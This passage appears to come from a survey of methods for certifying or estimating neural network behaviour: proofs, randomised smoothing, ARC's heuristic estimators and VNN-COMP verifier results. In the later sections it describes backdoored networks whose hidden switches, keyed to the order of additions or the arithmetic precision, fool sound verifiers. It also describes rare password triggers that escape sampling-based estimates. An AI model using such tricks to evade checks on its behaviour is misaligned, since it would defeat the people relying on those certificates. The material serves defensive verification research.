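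Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this idea to small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had one layer and had learned to output the largest of K numbers. They aimed to prove a lower bound on accuracy, averaged over all inputs. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, a brute-force proof would need to run the network on about 17 million inputs. A proof based on how the network finds the largest number can handle many inputs at once.

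*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a proved bound on the network's performance. The explanation determines which simplifications the program makes, and the program bounds the error of each one, so a wrong explanation makes the bound looser but not false.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. They found preliminary evidence that understanding a model better allows shorter proofs, and that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound for a given proof length. Shortening a proof without such an explanation usually loosens the bound.

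The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was what they call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for the weights exactly, and what it leaves out looks like noise. This noise mostly cancels in the real network, but a proof has to allow for the worst case at every step, and the allowances build up. IBP becomes loose for much the same reason. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case allowances with typical-case ones, which would mean giving up the proof.

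### Guarantees that depend on random samples

PROVEN can certify that a label stays the same with probability at least 99.99%. This probability is over the inputs, and the proof of the lower bound involves no chance. The percentage in a statistical certificate instead describes how often the certifying procedure gives a true answer. For example, the rule of three gives a limit on the failure rate that is correct in at least 95% of tests.

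Randomised smoothing provides certificates of this kind. It adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If that label's true share q is above one half, no change to the input smaller than σΦ⁻¹(q) can alter the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative probability. With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.99, this distance is 1.16. The theorem is exact, but q must be estimated from samples, so the certificate could be wrong with a small, chosen probability. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

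Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) add sampling to CROWN and similar methods in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*. They run the network on random inputs from the region and use the smallest and largest values seen at each neuron's input in place of proved limits. The sampled range is never wider than the true one, so it usually gives tighter linear bounds.

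The method does not guarantee that its limits hold for every input. If the largest of n sampled values serves as a neuron's upper limit, then with probability 1 − Rⁿ the limit holds for at least a share R of all inputs. For R = 99.9% and a confidence of 99%, n must be at least 4,603. Guaranteeing this for a whole network takes far more samples. With 1,000 neurons, the formula from Marzari and colleagues requires about 11.5 million for each neuron. They also bound the gap between the sampled and true extremes using extreme value theory, which infers the behaviour of unseen extremes from the sampled ones.

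The method is very likely to miss the hidden trigger. With 4,603 random inputs, there is a 99.6% chance that none of them makes all 20 activations +1. In that case, the largest sampled sum is at most 18, so the input to the trigger's ReLU appears always to be negative, and the method certifies that the trigger never fires. This is false for about one input in a million, which the guarantee allows.

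In return, the method can certify larger changes to an input. With at least 99% confidence, Marzari and colleagues certified changes up to 3.31 times as large as PROVEN could, up to 2.26 times as large as randomised smoothing could, and up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case verifiers could. They also obtained answers on competition problems that the best worst-case verifiers had not resolved.

### The largest networks so far

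Wang and Tsiotras, whose tests of PROVEN appear above, obtained some of the results for the largest networks with their own method. It splits cases on whether a ReLU is on or off, as worst-case verifiers do, instead of dividing the input space, which suits it to networks with many inputs. On a set of digit classifiers with 784 inputs, it settled 100% of cases, compared with 19% for Boetius and colleagues' method. On the collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs, it settled 48%, compared with 92% for Boetius and colleagues' method.

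The new method is sound and complete in theory. But each case is now a region with many slanted faces, and computing its probability exactly is slow when there are many inputs. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimate these probabilities by Monte Carlo sampling, so their published certificates are statistical, with confidence nearly always above 99.99%.

The following are among the largest examples published by 2026:

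| Method | Network | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVEN, as reimplemented by Wang and Tsiotras | 3,072 inputs, ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | settled 50% of cases | proved bounds, often inconclusive |
| Wang and Tsiotras | the same | settled 100% of cases | statistical |
| Boetius and colleagues | 5 inputs, 300 neurons | bounds 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points apart after an hour | proved |
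| Li and colleagues | 9 inputs, 100 neurons | bounds 8 to 65 percentage points apart | proved |
| Gross and colleagues | one-layer transformers without the usual ReLU-type layers | lower bounds on accuracy | proved |

The first two rows concern small colour images with a little noise, and the question was again whether the label stays the same at least 95% of the time. Plain sampling can also answer this, because by Hoeffding's inequality about 50,000 runs are enough to estimate any such probability to within one percentage point with 99.99% confidence, whatever the size of the network.

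## What can an estimate without a proof promise?

No proved bound yet comes close to determining a one-in-a-billion failure rate in a large network. Moment and cumulant methods give an estimate, but the theorems supporting them cover only random networks, and only on average. Since 2022, researchers at the Alignment Research Center have tried to work out what makes an unproved estimate reasonable, and how close to the truth we should expect it to be.

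### Treating quantities as unrelated

They start from the presumption of independence, which appeared earlier with the hidden trigger. In its simplest form, it means estimating the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y when we know of no relationship between the two.

Christiano and colleagues take their main example from number theory. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes up to N that differ by 2. They aren't quite independent. For example, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, all the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, and the corrected formula agrees well with actual counts.

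The same reasoning, applied to x and x + 1, gives probability 1 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers are both prime. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The "probability 1" accounted only for an unlucky outcome among unrelated events, not for a relationship left out of the argument.

Such relationships can be hard to find. The presumption of independence predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers with probability 1, and about three solutions with a and b up to a million. The equation has no such solutions, and the explanation depends on an algebraic identity that few people would notice.

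In both networks and circuits, treating two parts as independent can give a wrong estimate when they share an input. In one small logic circuit from the 2022 paper, two gates are each on 3/8 of the time, and the circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of them is on. If the gates were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. The true probability is 25%, because the shared input tends to turn both gates on together.

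### Three conditions that each hold once in a million

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a catastrophe detector. Suppose the detector flags an output only if three conditions hold, each with probability 10⁻⁶, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while according to the paper, estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

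Three million runs is rather few. With a million runs for each condition, there is a 75% chance that at least one condition never appears, in which case the whole estimate is zero. With a hundred million runs each, still far fewer than 10¹⁸ in total, the typical error of the product falls to about 17%.

The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they aren't, the chance that all three hold could be anything from 0 to 10⁻⁶. Suppose one input in a billion contains a password that triggers all three, and they are otherwise independent. The password makes each condition only 0.1% more frequent, which is too small a change to notice in a hundred million runs. But a catastrophe happens once in a billion runs, a billion times as often as estimated.

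### What a good estimator should satisfy

Christiano and colleagues wanted general rules for making and revising such estimates. They define a *heuristic estimator* as a program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It resembles a proof checker, but it can give an answer without a complete proof. The estimator doesn't have to find the arguments itself.

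A sound interval is a poor source of estimates if we know nothing about where in the interval the truth lies. For example, suppose we estimate each quantity by the midpoint of its tightest proved bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with nothing else provable about them. The four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each lie between 0 and 1, so each gets an estimate of 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, but they should add up to 1, because exactly one of the products equals 1 and the others equal 0.

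The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- If an argument proves that X is at least 0, its estimate of X is never negative, whatever other arguments it receives.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change its estimate.
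- It multiplies the estimates of X and Y to estimate XY, unless an argument gives a reason to think they are related.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Cumulant propagation lacks the third, since it can estimate the average of a square to be negative. For logic circuits, an algorithm based on linear programming has the second and third properties, but uninformative arguments change its answers.

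The list doesn't require every new argument to improve the estimate, because even an ideal estimator couldn't guarantee that. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, so the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the valid proof has doubled the error from 1 to 2. Sound bounds are better in this respect, because a new proof can narrow an interval but never has to widen it.

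Someone who chooses which arguments to present can exploit this weakness, for instance by calculating only the positive terms of a long sum. It is an open question whether the estimator should detect such cherry-picking or whether a separate measure should mark the argument as bad.

### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for a further property to narrow down the choice. Their idea is that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that an estimate was probably too low, that estimate should already have been higher.

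Their example adds up the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on to √120. With no further information, each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5. With proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate reaches the exact answer, 78. But before seeing any of the proofs, the estimator should expect its later estimate to be 90 on average. In symbols, if G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is a smaller set contained in Π, then

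G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Conditional averages in probability theory obey the same rule, known as the law of iterated expectations. But the rule may be too easy a test for estimators, because an estimator could detect any question about its own future estimate and repeat its present one. The rule also gives little guidance on ordinary questions, because it always involves the estimator's own code.

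The 2024 paper therefore tried replacing the outer G with a real average over a chosen distribution of problems. The errors must then average to zero and be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors of the answer. If they were correlated with one, adding some multiple of that predictor to the estimate would reduce the average squared error.

This version allows impossible estimates of the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is the sum of all products formed by taking one entry from each row, with no two from the same column. It can be estimated quickly from the row sums, the column sums or the total of all entries. Combining these three estimates by linear regression gives errors with the required properties. But the combined estimate is negative for a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s, although a matrix without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. Multiplying the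 row and column estimates and dividing by the estimate from the total avoids negative values for matrices without negative entries, but the errors no longer have the required properties.

In another test problem, finding the exact regression weights for combining just two estimates was #P-hard. The results also depend on the distribution of problems, and there is no obvious way to choose that distribution. The 2024 paper rejects this version and leaves open how to formalise the idea.

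### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Center adopted a more concrete standard, which was to do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. Neyman and colleagues call the conjecture that this is always possible the *matching sampling principle*. It has these ingredients:

- The *architecture* M is the general design of the network, and the *parameters* θ are its weights and biases. The aim is to estimate the average of M_θ(c, x) over random inputs x, for a given context c.
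- The *explanation* π, also called advice, describes the structure in the parameters. It can be about as long as the list of parameters, and people needn't be able to understand it.
- The *estimator* G receives the parameters, the context, the explanation and a tolerance ε.

The principle states that every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of its parameters has an explanation, such that for every ε:

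- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than that of sampling with 1/ε² runs, which is ε² times the variance of the output.
- G is mechanistic.

Without the context, the "explanation" could simply be the average, 0.42, and G could output it. The context prevents this if there are many possible contexts, because a list of all the answers would be longer than the principle allows.

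Only the requirement that G be *mechanistic* rules out sampling, which satisfies the other two. The term has no formal definition, but Neyman and colleagues use it for estimates deduced from a network's structure rather than inferred from its outputs. Suppose a network has 1,000 possible inputs, and a rough argument puts its average output at 0.5. We run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator counts the 100 known outputs as 1 and the other 900 as 0.5, which gives 0.55. If the network always outputs 1, the mechanistic estimate is much less accurate than the sampling estimate until someone explains why it does.

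Banning random numbers wouldn't capture the difference. As Christiano and colleagues noted in 2022, a sampler could choose its inputs with a fixed, random-looking formula. It would then be deterministic but reveal no more about why the network behaves as it does.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) gives a working definition of a mechanistic estimator as one that never assumes that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has seen. This applies to the network, its parts and anything calculated from them. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator can't assume that they are correlated in general. By this definition, the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ for the three conditions is only partly mechanistic, because the three separate probabilities came from sampling. Winer warns that the definition doesn't fully convey the concept.

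A mechanistic estimate can also be very crude. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* gives the example of a model that chooses among ten numbers. Before any analysis, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy.

### Why sampling might be matchable

Sampling detects any large departure from a default estimate, whatever its cause. Neyman and colleagues argue that a method confined to structure could do as well, because a departure too large to be chance must have a structural cause, which an explanation can identify. Whatever remains is effectively random, and the estimator can use its time to check it directly.

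Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only ten affect the output, and by chance the output is 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. Given an explanation that identifies the ten bits, the estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. If it can run only 512, it counts each of the others as 0.5, and its typical error is about 0.011, compared with about 0.022 for sampling with 512 runs. The estimator's advantage is small here because the remaining combinations have no structure for it to use.

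This example also suggests why the principle requires only that an estimator match sampling. Neyman and colleagues expect a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better on trained networks, which have much more structure. That expectation is separate from the principle, but estimating rare failures depends on it, because matching sampling is of very little use when an event is rare.

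An estimator can meet an error requirement and still miss a rare failure completely. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a four-digit lock that may open for only one combination. If one combination in 10,000 works, always answering "zero" has a squared error of 10⁻⁸, and sampling needs about 10,000 tries to do as well. For a failure rate of one in a billion, "zero" has a smaller expected squared error than sampling with fewer than about a billion runs, so it meets the error requirement for any such number of runs.

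For a method to be useful, the explanation must exist and the method must also be able to find it. A variant called "train and explain" is the conjecture that, for any training algorithm, another algorithm with similar resources can build the explanation during training. If building the explanation took as much computation as training, the total computation would double.

### Results on random products

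The clearest successes so far are on problems with random parameters, where there is no learned structure to explain. Cumulant propagation on wide random networks is one of them. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) describe several others in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. In each, the task is to average a product

F(c₁, x) F(c₂, x) ⋯ F(cₖ, x)

over random x, where the contexts c₁, …, cₖ are also random but known to the estimator. They studied three cases:

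- For *random half-spaces*, each factor is 1 if x lies on the correct side of a random plane through the origin, and 0 otherwise. The average is the probability that all k neurons in a one-layer ReLU network are on.
- For *random 3-SAT*, each factor is 1 if x satisfies a random logical clause with three literals. The average is the share of assignments that satisfy the whole formula.
- For *random permanents*, x is a random way of matching rows to columns, and each factor is the entry it selects from one row.

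The algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the running product after each step, because multiplying everything out would take too long. For half-spaces, it keeps a low-degree polynomial in x. The remaining factors are random, but their distribution is known, so the algorithm can identify which features of the running product are likely to affect the final average and drop the rest.

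On half-spaces and 3-SAT, this method matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, but on permanents it is further behind sampling. It relies on the symmetry of the random factors to identify the important features quickly, and the weights of a trained network have no such symmetry. In November 2025, Neyman and colleagues reported only partial progress on trained networks, for two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer where only the second layer is trained.

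### The counterexample of December 2026

The Center also spent about six months on a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling outright. With n runs, sampling has a mean squared error of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the output. Adding up these errors for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives

σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …),

which grows without limit, though slowly. After a million terms it is only about 14σ². The conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator could always keep this total, the *cumulative squared error*, finite. That requires an advantage over sampling that grows roughly like the logarithm of n.

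*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) presents estimators that achieve this for several problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But on 4 December 2026 the researchers reported that the general conjecture is false. An internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample just as they were about to release their paper, and they checked it in the proof assistant Lean.

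The counterexample uses a long chain of random maps. An input starts in one of many states, each layer sends it to another state, and the output depends on which half of the states it ends in. This disproves only the version of the conjecture that measures an algorithm's work by how many values it looks up. Disproving the version about computing time may require assuming that certain problems are hard to compute, so Hilton and colleagues describe that version as very likely false.

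If the stronger conjecture were true, and some mechanistic estimator always beat sampling outright, researchers could search for estimators that did so without having to define "mechanistic" or judge whether each one qualified. AI systems are much better at searches with a formal goal like this. But the counterexample shows that no such estimator exists for some problems. Beating sampling is also a flawed test of whether an estimator is mechanistic, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random inputs with evenly spread ones, often pass it without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues still find the test useful as a rough target for AI systems, but they no longer prioritize this line of research.

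They consider the result only slight evidence against the matching sampling principle. The principle requires a mechanistic estimator to do as well as sampling, and one may exist even for a problem on which nothing beats sampling by the required margin. But the principle is also hard to refute, because someone would have to show that no mechanistic estimator matches sampling on some problem, and "mechanistic" has not yet been defined.

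## Tests of sound verifiers on trained networks

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has publicly tested sound verifiers every year since 2020. Research teams propose networks and properties, and the organisers run every team's verifier on rented machines of equal cost. A verifier can return a proof or a counterexample, or fail to decide within the time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right.

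*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had 3,618 cases on 553 networks. Time limits ranged from about 20 seconds to an hour per case. α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN's bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor (GPU), won, as it had in 2025. Second place went to vibecheck, which a two-person team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent.

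### How much the verifiers decide

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN decided 2,575 of the 2,699 cases in the main track, or 95%. The verifier proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082. However, 1,080 of the cases involved networks with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and α,β-CROWN decided all of them. It decided 92% of the other cases.

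The rate varied widely between benchmarks. These are some from the main track and from a second track of less popular benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Cases | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
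| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, but some of its cases change only a single pixel, which leaves few ReLUs unstable. The transformer, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could verify, so their rates understate how often a verifier succeeds on a typical image.

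The collision-avoidance networks show how much faster exact verification has become. When Katz and colleagues first verified them in 2017, some cases took days and others never finished. In 2025, three tools decided all 186 cases within a limit of 116 seconds per case, and one of the tools, nnenum, took less than two seconds on many cases.

Another benchmark consists of ReLU networks that encode 100 random logical formulas with up to 100 variables each, using a construction similar to the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Three tools solved all 100 instances, so verification is manageable for many individual networks even though it is hard in the worst case.

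### Transformers and language

Transformers are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks because they multiply activations by one another and use functions such as softmax, which involves exponentials and division. The transformer benchmark therefore uses small networks, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and replaces the usual normalisation with a simpler kind. The two networks label small photographs correctly about 60% of the time. The property to be proved is that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. With 100 seconds per case, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 cases. No tool found a counterexample in any of the other 75, so those cases remain undecided.

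The image generators include convolutional networks and vision transformers. They generate the view from a car with another vehicle ahead at a requested distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Three tools decided all 21 cases, but only five inputs vary in each case, and only within small ranges.

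No benchmark in the 2025 round verified a language model itself, though the sentence classifiers come closest. A language model turns a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The designers generated reworded versions of each sentence and took the smallest box containing their lists of numbers. The small network must give every point in the box the right class.

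This held for 433 boxes and failed for 647. A counterexample is a point in the box, which may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers a new rewording only if the language model places it inside the box, and it doesn't cover the language model itself. The proofs of Gross and colleagues cover whole transformers, but only with one layer and for a simple task.

### Training a network to be verifiable

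A verifier can prove much more about a network that was trained for verification. The usual measure is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that changing each pixel by at most ε does not change the label.

In 2018, Gowal and colleagues used IBP bounds to train networks. For each training image, IBP gives a lower bound on the correct label's lead in score over each other label. Training minimises a loss that is large when the lead is small or negative. They calculated this loss from the lower bounds instead of the actual leads, so it was at least as large as the loss on any permitted version of the image. If all the lower bounds are above zero, IBP has proved that no permitted change to the image can change the label. To keep training stable, they started with the ordinary loss and a tiny ε, then gradually moved to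 the IBP loss and the full ε.

Methods based on IBP currently give the best results, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, even though tighter bounds exist. This may be partly because training changes the network to suit the bound. Mao and colleagues found IBP fairly tight on networks trained with it.

Looser bounds aren't always better for training. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output, and can shift to pure IBP during training. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They found that high certified accuracy at ε = 8/255 required an almost complete shift to IBP, but at ε = 2/255 it was better to keep more of the CROWN bound.

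### Training on quantities that are not sound

The IBP loss can be far above the true worst-case loss, and training to reduce it lowers ordinary accuracy. Newer methods therefore train on a less demanding loss. SABR first uses an attack to find a damaging image among the permitted ones, then runs IBP on a small box around that image. This box covers only part of the permitted set, so the result isn't a sound bound for the whole set.

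MTL-IBP mixes two losses:

α × (IBP loss) + (1 − α) × (loss on the attack's image).

The IBP loss is never below the true worst-case loss and the attack loss is never above it, so the mixture can fall on either side. For example, suppose the true worst-case loss is 1, the attack reaches 0.8 and IBP gives 3. If the IBP loss has weight α = 0.1, the mixture is 1.02, which is much closer to the true loss than IBP's 3. With α = 0.05, the mixture is 0.91, which is too low to be an upper bound.

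This does no harm to the proofs, because they don't use the training loss. After training, a complete verifier such as α,β-CROWN checks each test image on the finished network. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, includes these results:

| Images | ε | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | on attacked images only | 99.5% | 99.0% | about 0% |
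| MNIST digits | 0.1 | IBP | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | SABR | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | IBP | 98.5% | 94.3% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | IBP | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | a method from 2023 | 50.0% | 35.7% | 35.3% |

The true share of robust images lies between the last two columns, because an attack can miss a counterexample and a verifier can miss a proof. The network trained only on attacked images may be the most robust in the table, but these bounds hardly narrow the range, since the verifier certified none of the first ten images with 1,000 seconds for each. For the other networks, the gap is at most half a percentage point, so the network itself limits the certified accuracy, and a better verifier would add almost nothing. Networks with ordinary training classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so certified training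 loses a great deal of accuracy even when pixels change by only two brightness steps.

More careful tuning recovers some of the lost accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos automatically searched many training settings for each method, looking for the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy instead of a single best score. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, this raised both of SABR's accuracies by more than a percentage point over the best published results. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 categories and ε = 1/255, both of MTL-IBP's rose by about two points. But at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 all the methods performed about equally well, and certified training has improved only marginally since Gowal and colleagues introduced it.

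Published scores are too high because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. In experiments, networks tuned on separate images always did worse. Tuning on the test images inflates the average score expected on new images, but it doesn't invalidate the proof for any individual test image.

The final check takes a lot of computation. Verifying the SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours, and the same networks still ranked highest.

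The success of SABR and MTL-IBP shows that people can train a network on an unsound quantity if a sound check follows. The proof depends only on the final weights, so a misleading training loss may reduce the number of proofs that succeed, but it can't make a false property provable. Developers could likewise train on a moment or cumulant estimate, but they would still need a sound verifier that could handle the finished network. So far, such verifiers handle only fairly small networks or small sets of inputs.

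### Wrong verdicts in the competition

A sound verifier should never give a false proof, but a program that implements a sound method can have bugs, and not every competition tool is meant to be sound. In 2025, the organisers also found that a counterexample could break a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. They therefore scored the results twice, first accepting a counterexample only if it broke the property exactly when they reran it, and then allowing a tolerance of 0.000001. The wrong verdicts in the main track, which include claimed counterexamples that a tool failed to supply, were as follows:

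| Tool | Exact rule | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They count a proof as wrong only when another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof that no tool refutes still earns points.

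SobolBox samples inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and treats the range it finds as complete. Its developer describes the resulting "proofs" as high-confidence but unsound. With the tolerance, it was wrong on 403 of the 1,031 sentence-classifier cases it decided, even though these networks have only 30 inputs.

NNV also offers a statistical method for larger networks. On CIFAR-100, it reported 190 of the 200 properties as proved, which put NNV first under the exact rule, far ahead of α,β-CROWN. With the tolerance, 19 of the 190 verdicts were wrong and NNV came last.

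The designers of the SoundnessBench benchmark hid a counterexample in every case, so the right answer is known. In 2025 it had 50 cases, and α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 and reported 12 false proofs, while CORA found none and reported 18 false proofs. The exact rule gave points for these false proofs. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, which may have given its tool an advantage, but a false proof by another tool is still an error.

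### Proofs about exact arithmetic and networks that round

Even a verifier without bugs may prove a property of a function that differs from the one the computer runs. Verifiers analyse a network in exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each operation, so its result can depend on the order of the additions. For example, the sum 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ is exactly 2, and standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 2 when adding from left to right. If the computer starts with 2⁵³ and then adds the 1s one at a time, each 1 is lost to rounding, and subtracting 2⁵³ leaves 0.

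Most sound verifiers already allow for rounding in their own calculations, so that their bounds contain the exact value. Evaluating this sum from left to right in interval arithmetic gives the bounds [2, 2], which contain the exact value but not the 0 that another computer may produce.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this problem is general. If a computer may add numbers in any order, then for some inputs and some order of addition, its result can fall outside the interval that IBP calculates. CROWN and zonotope methods have the same problem because they reduce to interval arithmetic for a plain sum.

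To test whether this matters in practice, they took a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy and built five versions with a hidden switch that reverses the network's normal behaviour. In two versions the switch responds to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and in the other three to the order of addition. The image has no effect on the switch. When the switch is on, accuracy falls to 0.11%.

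They ran the three order-dependent versions in eight environments, which differed in software, processor and the number of images processed at once. One version failed in five of the eight and another in one. With one common software library on a GPU, the first version had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time. The third version never failed, but another computer could add numbers in an order that triggers its switch.

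Szász and colleagues then gave the altered networks to eight verifiers, including versions of CROWN, DeepPoly and zonotope methods. A verifier that was sound for the deployed network would have certified none of the 100 test images. The results were:

| Hidden switch responds to | Verifiers that were not fooled |
|---|---|
| Order of addition, easiest version | 8 of 8 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 4 of 8 |
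| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 |
| Precision | 0 of 8 |

The successes on the harder version were probably luck, since the theory doesn't guarantee that these verifiers cover every order. Exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help either, because the deployed network would still round.

An attacker who controls the weights builds these networks. An honestly trained network isn't designed to amplify rounding errors, so these errors probably matter only when an output is very close to the limit. But people who rely on a certificate can't assume that rounding is harmless if they don't trust the source of the network.

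Bound propagation is sound for a deployed network if the computer always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. Covering every possible order would be much harder, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit.

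*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network as software that calculates with rounded numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding in certificates based on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Among the tools in the 2026 competition, PyRAT is sound under floating-point arithmetic on CPUs but not on GPUs, according to its developers. Another tool, ACT, compares its bounds with runs of the network to catch errors in the verifier.

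The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. A tolerance had allowed a proof and a counterexample to both be correct, because the proof was about the original property and the counterexample was about a slightly relaxed one. In 2026 a counterexample had to meet the input conditions exactly, and the organisers recalculated its output with one fixed version of the software. If the output violated the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample couldn't refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference calculation also rounds, so the results in the closest cases still depend on the software.

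In the longer term, the organisers want to require a proof that a separate program can check. Checking the proof would expose false proofs like those on SoundnessBench without anyone finding a counterexample. It wouldn't expose the hidden switches unless the proof also described how the computer running the network adds and rounds.

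## Tests of moment and cumulant propagation on random and trained networks

Researchers test an estimate against the true value, which they usually get by running the network a huge number of times. Most of the careful tests use networks with random weights, because these are easy to generate and are the only networks the theorems cover. Far fewer tests use trained networks.

### Random networks with up to 12 hidden layers

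Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They tracked cumulants up to order K, with K from 1 to 4. For each setting they generated five networks, ran each on 2³⁴ random inputs (about 17 billion), and used the average output as the ground truth.

They divided the mean squared error by the variance of a single run's output. In these units, sampling with N runs has an error of exactly 1/N, so an estimate with an error of 0.000001 is as good as a million runs. At width 256, with the same number of arithmetic operations for both methods, the best versions of the algorithm compared with sampling as follows:

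| Hidden layers | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | the algorithm is exact |
| 2 | error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's |
| 4 | error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

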